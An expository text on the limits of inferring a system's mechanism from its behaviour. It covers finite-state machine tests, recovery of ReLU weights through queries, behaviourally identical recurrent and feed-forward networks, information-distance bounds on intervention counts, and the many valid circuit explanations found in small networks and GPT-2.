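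If two machines with n and m states behave differently, a test of at most n + m − 2 inputs can show it. This limit comes from grouping all the states of both machines by the output they show, then splitting any group whose members move to different groups after the same input, and repeating until nothing changes. There are at least two groups at the start and at most n + m at the end. Each round that splits a group adds at least one, so there are at most n + m − 2 such rounds, and states that end up in different groups show different outputs after at most that many inputs. For the machines with three and four states, the limit is five presses.

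This limit is useful only to someone who knows how many states the machines can have. Suppose a sealed box has lit up on every third press for 1,000 presses. It could still never light up again, but only if it had about a thousand states. If an experimenter knows that the box has at most ten states, they can rule this out after eleven presses, since 3 + 10 − 2 = 11. Without a known maximum, no finite test can rule it out.

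Having only one copy of a machine can also make it impossible to identify the machine's starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts Moore's proof that even when every pair of a machine's states can be told apart by some experiment, there may be no single experiment that always reveals the starting state. His example has four states.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
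|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Input 0 separates state 1 from state 2 but sends states 1 and 3 to the same state. Input 1 separates state 1 from state 3 but sends states 1 and 2 to the same state. Whichever input comes first destroys evidence that the other would have provided. This problem is more serious for brains, because researchers can usually restart an artificial network and try both inputs.

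### Recovering weights from bends in the output

Neural networks calculate with real numbers, so they don't have a short list of states. But Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that chosen inputs can reveal the weights of some networks built from ReLU units. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

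A network with one unit might output 3 × ReLU(2x − 4). The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio 4/2, and the change in slope gives the product 2 × 3. But 6 × ReLU(x − 2) gives the same output for every x, so no input can determine how the 6 is divided between the incoming and outgoing weights. Changing the order of the units in a layer also leaves every output the same.

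With two inputs, the points where a first-layer unit switches on or off form a straight line, and with more inputs they form a flat surface. A deeper unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units. The algorithm queries the network along random lines and narrows down the points where the output bends. It then fits a flat surface to nearby points and checks whether the surface continues far away. The surfaces that continue everywhere belong to the first layer.

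Rolnick and Körding proved that this procedure recovers the weights, up to scaling and order, for almost all ReLU networks that meet certain conditions. The main condition is that the boundaries of connected units intersect. In experiments on small networks, they recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks. No query can recover weights that have no effect on the output, such as a weight connecting two units that are never active together. The method also fails when noise is added to the output.

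As with Moore's machines, the experimenter has to know what kind of system is being tested. The algorithm attributes every bend to a ReLU unit, but a program with the rule "return 0 below 2, otherwise return 6x − 12" gives the same outputs as the one-unit network and contains no units. The queries can find the weights of a ReLU network but cannot establish that the system is a ReLU network. Researchers can also have complete access to a network's weights and still disagree about how it works, as they did about Clock and Pizza.

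### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition) describes two small systems that give the same outputs but are organized quite differently inside. Both consist of four units that are either on or off and update in steps. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The feed-forward system is a chain in which the first unit is on with probability 0.5 and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

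In both systems, the input is the state of unit 1. Two steps later, the experimenter reads the output from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. The output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both systems, whatever states the other units started in.

In the recurrent network, the units other than unit 1 cancel out. After one step, unit 2 holds the parity of units 1, 3 and 4, which is whether an odd number of them were on. Unit 3 holds the parity of 1, 2 and 4, and unit 4 holds that of 1, 2 and 3. Unit 1 then takes the parity of these three values. Its own original value appears in them three times and each of the others appears twice. Anything that appears twice has no effect on a parity, so only unit 1's original value, the input, remains.

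The error rates also match. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, and fidelities multiply in a calculation of this kind. The four units have fidelities of 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, with a product of 0.155. The chain makes two copies, each with a fidelity of 0.394, so its product is 0.394², which is also 0.155. In both cases, the output is right with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%.

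He and colleagues measure the internal difference with integrated information, written φ. Roughly, φ is how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of 0 because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting that unit's incoming connections changes nothing. A prominent and disputed theory identifies φ with consciousness, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

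These twins match only at a delay of two steps. After one step or three, unit 1 of the recurrent network would differ from the corresponding link of the chain. But He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward twin for any given delay. Their construction gives the twin a new layer of units for every time step, so a four-unit network observed after T steps has a twin with 4(T + 1) units, which is 12 units for two steps and 4,004 for a thousand. An experimenter who knew the maximum size of the system could therefore rule out twins built this way by waiting long enough, as with the light that might go dark after a thousand presses.

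### The minimum cost of a claim

The twins are an extreme case of a general problem. To establish a claim about a mechanism, such as "φ is above zero", a researcher has to rule out the other mechanisms that would make it false. How much work this takes depends on how different the data would look under the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

He and colleagues express this difference as an information distance, D*. In each trial, the researcher takes some action a, such as setting the input and reading one unit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare predictors of Markov chains, gives the average evidence from one such trial for the true mechanism over a rival. If a share wₐ of the trials goes to action a, then

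D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σ wₐ KL(true results of a ‖ rival's results of a) ].

Among the rivals that would make the claim false, the minimum selects the one hardest to separate from the truth. The maximum selects the best division of trials among the available actions. Expected information gain instead averages over a list of hypotheses, weighted by probability, so it can be high even if one rival that would make the claim false remains.

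If the researcher accepts a probability of at most α of asserting a false claim, any method that is sure to establish the true claim eventually needs on average at least

log(1/α)/D*

trials, using natural logarithms. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.03 means at least 100 trials and a D* of 0.003 at least 1,000. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough. For the twins, D* is 0 as long as the researcher only sets the input and reads the output two steps later, because the chain makes the claim "φ is above zero" false and produces identical data.

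He and colleagues also proved that an adaptive experiment uses close to the minimum resources as α becomes very small, even if the researcher knows nothing about the true mechanism beforehand. At α = 0.05, their tests of circuits used between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum. The formula assumes that the researcher has specified every possible mechanism, because a rival outside that set does not count towards D*.

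### Recording units and setting them

Recording a single internal unit can be enough to tell the twin networks apart. He and colleagues calculated how quickly evidence for the recurrent network would build up if the sensor gave the wrong reading 10% of the time. Recording one unit would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, while recording a different unit would take 53. Recording all four units would take about four trials.

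The 17 trials separate two fully specified systems. Ruling out every mechanism that would make a claim false can take far more data. For a related parity network, establishing that φ was above 1.004 bits took a median of about 39,000 recorded steps, even when the network was assumed to belong to a family described by only four numbers.

Recording some of a network's units doesn't always distinguish it from another network either. In a five-unit parity network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend on those two units' fidelities only through their product. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 produce the same data as 0.5 and 0.64, because both products are 0.32. Longer recordings of the same units can't tell the two networks apart, but setting one unrecorded unit to a chosen value, even once, makes them respond differently.

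### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues applied the same reasoning to circuits in trained networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read up to six binary digits and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 networks answered correctly on every sequence, so their answers could not distinguish them on sequences of that length.

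The researchers used an interchange intervention to find which hidden units carried the parity. A network reads two different beginnings, a base and a donor. The researchers replace the activity of some hidden units in the base run with their activity in the donor run, and the network then reads the same ending. If those units carry the parity, the final answer should match the donor run's answer. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units for which this happened more than 90% of the time.

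| Units in the smallest sufficient set | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

These networks therefore store the parity differently, but they may use the same algorithm. Two networks might both flip a stored value at every 1 but spread that value over different numbers of units. The counts also depend on the 90% threshold. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three during training when the success rate of a three-unit set rose just past 90%, while accuracy stayed at or very near 100%.

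The distance from the threshold also determines how many interventions a test needs. The researchers tested versions of GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that isn't repeated. In the original GPT-2 small, the best three attention heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, so D* was about 0.00014. Establishing that three heads were enough took about 94,000 interventions in a typical simulated test. In a model with the same architecture but trained from a different random start, the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time. D* was about 0.043, and 391 interventions were enough.

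He and colleagues then studied seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", and predicted how many interventions each would need, before testing the claims with new interventions. They established 220 of the 223 claims, and the other three may still be true. Each established claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

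Showing that no smaller set of heads would work takes many more interventions than showing that a given set is enough, because researchers have to test every smaller set. When one model recalled the capitals of countries, 100 interventions showed that three heads were enough, but ruling out every pair took about 331,000. A related model with half as many parameters needed exactly two heads for the same task, although both models were essentially perfect at it.

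These tests are much better than the common practice of reading the success rate off a small sample. With 100 prompts, that practice produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. But establishing a claim shows only that a set of heads can carry the answer, not how they compute it.

### When inputs are no longer enough

A researcher needs internal evidence when all the remaining hypotheses predict the same output probabilities for every input the researcher can use. This is true of the induction head and the averaging circuit for Markov chains if both count exactly, and of the twins if the researcher can read only one output at one delay. Otherwise, internal evidence is optional, though it may take less work. If two hypotheses differ only slightly on the best available input, D* is small, and one internal recording may provide more evidence than thousands of further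 outputs.

A researcher can often check in advance whether any input separates the hypotheses by computing what each one predicts. When the hypotheses are networks, the researcher can search for a controversial stimulus, an input on which the networks disagree, but a failed search does not prove that none exists. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that even for simple on-off causal models, deciding whether a separating intervention exists below a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

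A recording may be enough to separate hypotheses that differ in something the researcher can record. The researcher has to intervene if the hypotheses produce the same recordings, or if the question is whether the network uses a quantity found in its activity. Like a set of inputs, a limited set of interventions can at best identify the group of mechanisms that give the same results under all of those interventions.

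### Many circuits in one small network

Complete access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for an exhaustive search, and tens of thousands of explanations of it passed standard tests.

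The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside a candidate part of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

For example, a unit might add the two inputs. To interpret it as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which its activity counts as 1.

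| Inputs | Activity | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

Both interpretations fit the unit's activity on every input. The choices multiply when a circuit contains several such units.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even interventions did not show which of the two algorithms the network used.

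The problem became worse in larger networks. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

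The totals overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain a calculation and a spare copy of it, and then both explanations are true. It is more serious that two different algorithms passed the same causal test, although XOR has only four possible inputs, so the algorithms have few opportunities to give different results.

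A preference for small circuits sometimes helps. In each of the five retrained copies of GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that only one of 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold. But in the XOR networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues question whether an otherwise good explanation should be rejected for having one extra unit. They also suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it leaves open which algorithm the network runs.

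### How flexible a translation can be

These tests rely on causal abstraction, in which a researcher translates the network's internal states into the variables of an algorithm. The algorithm counts as a correct description if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Whether an algorithm passes depends heavily on which translations the researcher allows.

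*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can match any algorithm if there is no restriction on the translation between them. One condition is that different inputs produce different hidden activity in the network. A flexible translation can then use that activity to work out what the algorithm would do, and find hidden activity that produces the required output. The network only has to preserve information about the input, because the translation does the calculation.

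Their experiments confirmed this on the task with the repeated name, using language models with random weights that could not do the task. With a sufficiently flexible translation, the interchange interventions still succeeded 100% of the time. A perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence about a mechanism unless the researcher also restricts the translation.

Most researchers allow only linear translations, which rotate or stretch the activity without computing much. This avoids the trivial matches, but some networks seem to store information in ways that a linear translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow, but they found that simpler translations became enough for a perfect score as training progressed. This suggests that the complexity of the translation is itself evidence, and that a match with a simple translation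 is still informative.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to run an algorithm. They accept that the choice of translation matters and give an example with two circuits that take four binary inputs.

The first circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. The second circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. It also stores whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal, but never uses that result. The stored result and the final answer together determine whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal, so a reversible translation turns every state of the second circuit into a state of the first.

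With inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1, the first check gives 1, the second gives 0, and the output is 0. If a researcher changes the first check to 0 in the first circuit, the two checks agree and the output becomes 1. In the second circuit, changing only the stored check leaves the output at 0. The translation hides this difference because it turns "change the first check" into "change the stored check and the final answer together".

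A stricter rule, which assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate group of units, would exclude this translation because the second check depends on the same stored value as the first. But it would also exclude networks that do spread several variables over the same units. Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of allowed translations should be tied to generalization and prediction. For example, a researcher could fit the translation on some inputs and test whether it predicts the effects of interventions on others. This would expose a translation that had only memorized its examples. It would be less useful against one that had learned to do the whole task itself, since that could generalize too.

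### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking only whether two networks work the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested this approach on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

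One method makes variants of a network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks use the same procedure, a variant of the first should be no more similar internally to the first network than to the second. The method gives the pair a score near 1 when internal similarity cannot be used to distinguish the networks, and near 0 when it can.

Networks built from the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the procedures were related. For language models completing sentences with a repeated name, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of their circuits had also found that the two families differ.

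The test with 600 networks is good evidence that internal activity can distinguish between procedures that are equally accurate. But the researchers built all 100 networks in a group from one original, and two networks that learned the same procedure independently might look less alike. The method also measures similarity with linear translations, so it depends on the same assumption about how networks store information. Sun and Toneva suggest using the method to find a small network that works like a large one, so that researchers need to explain only the small one.
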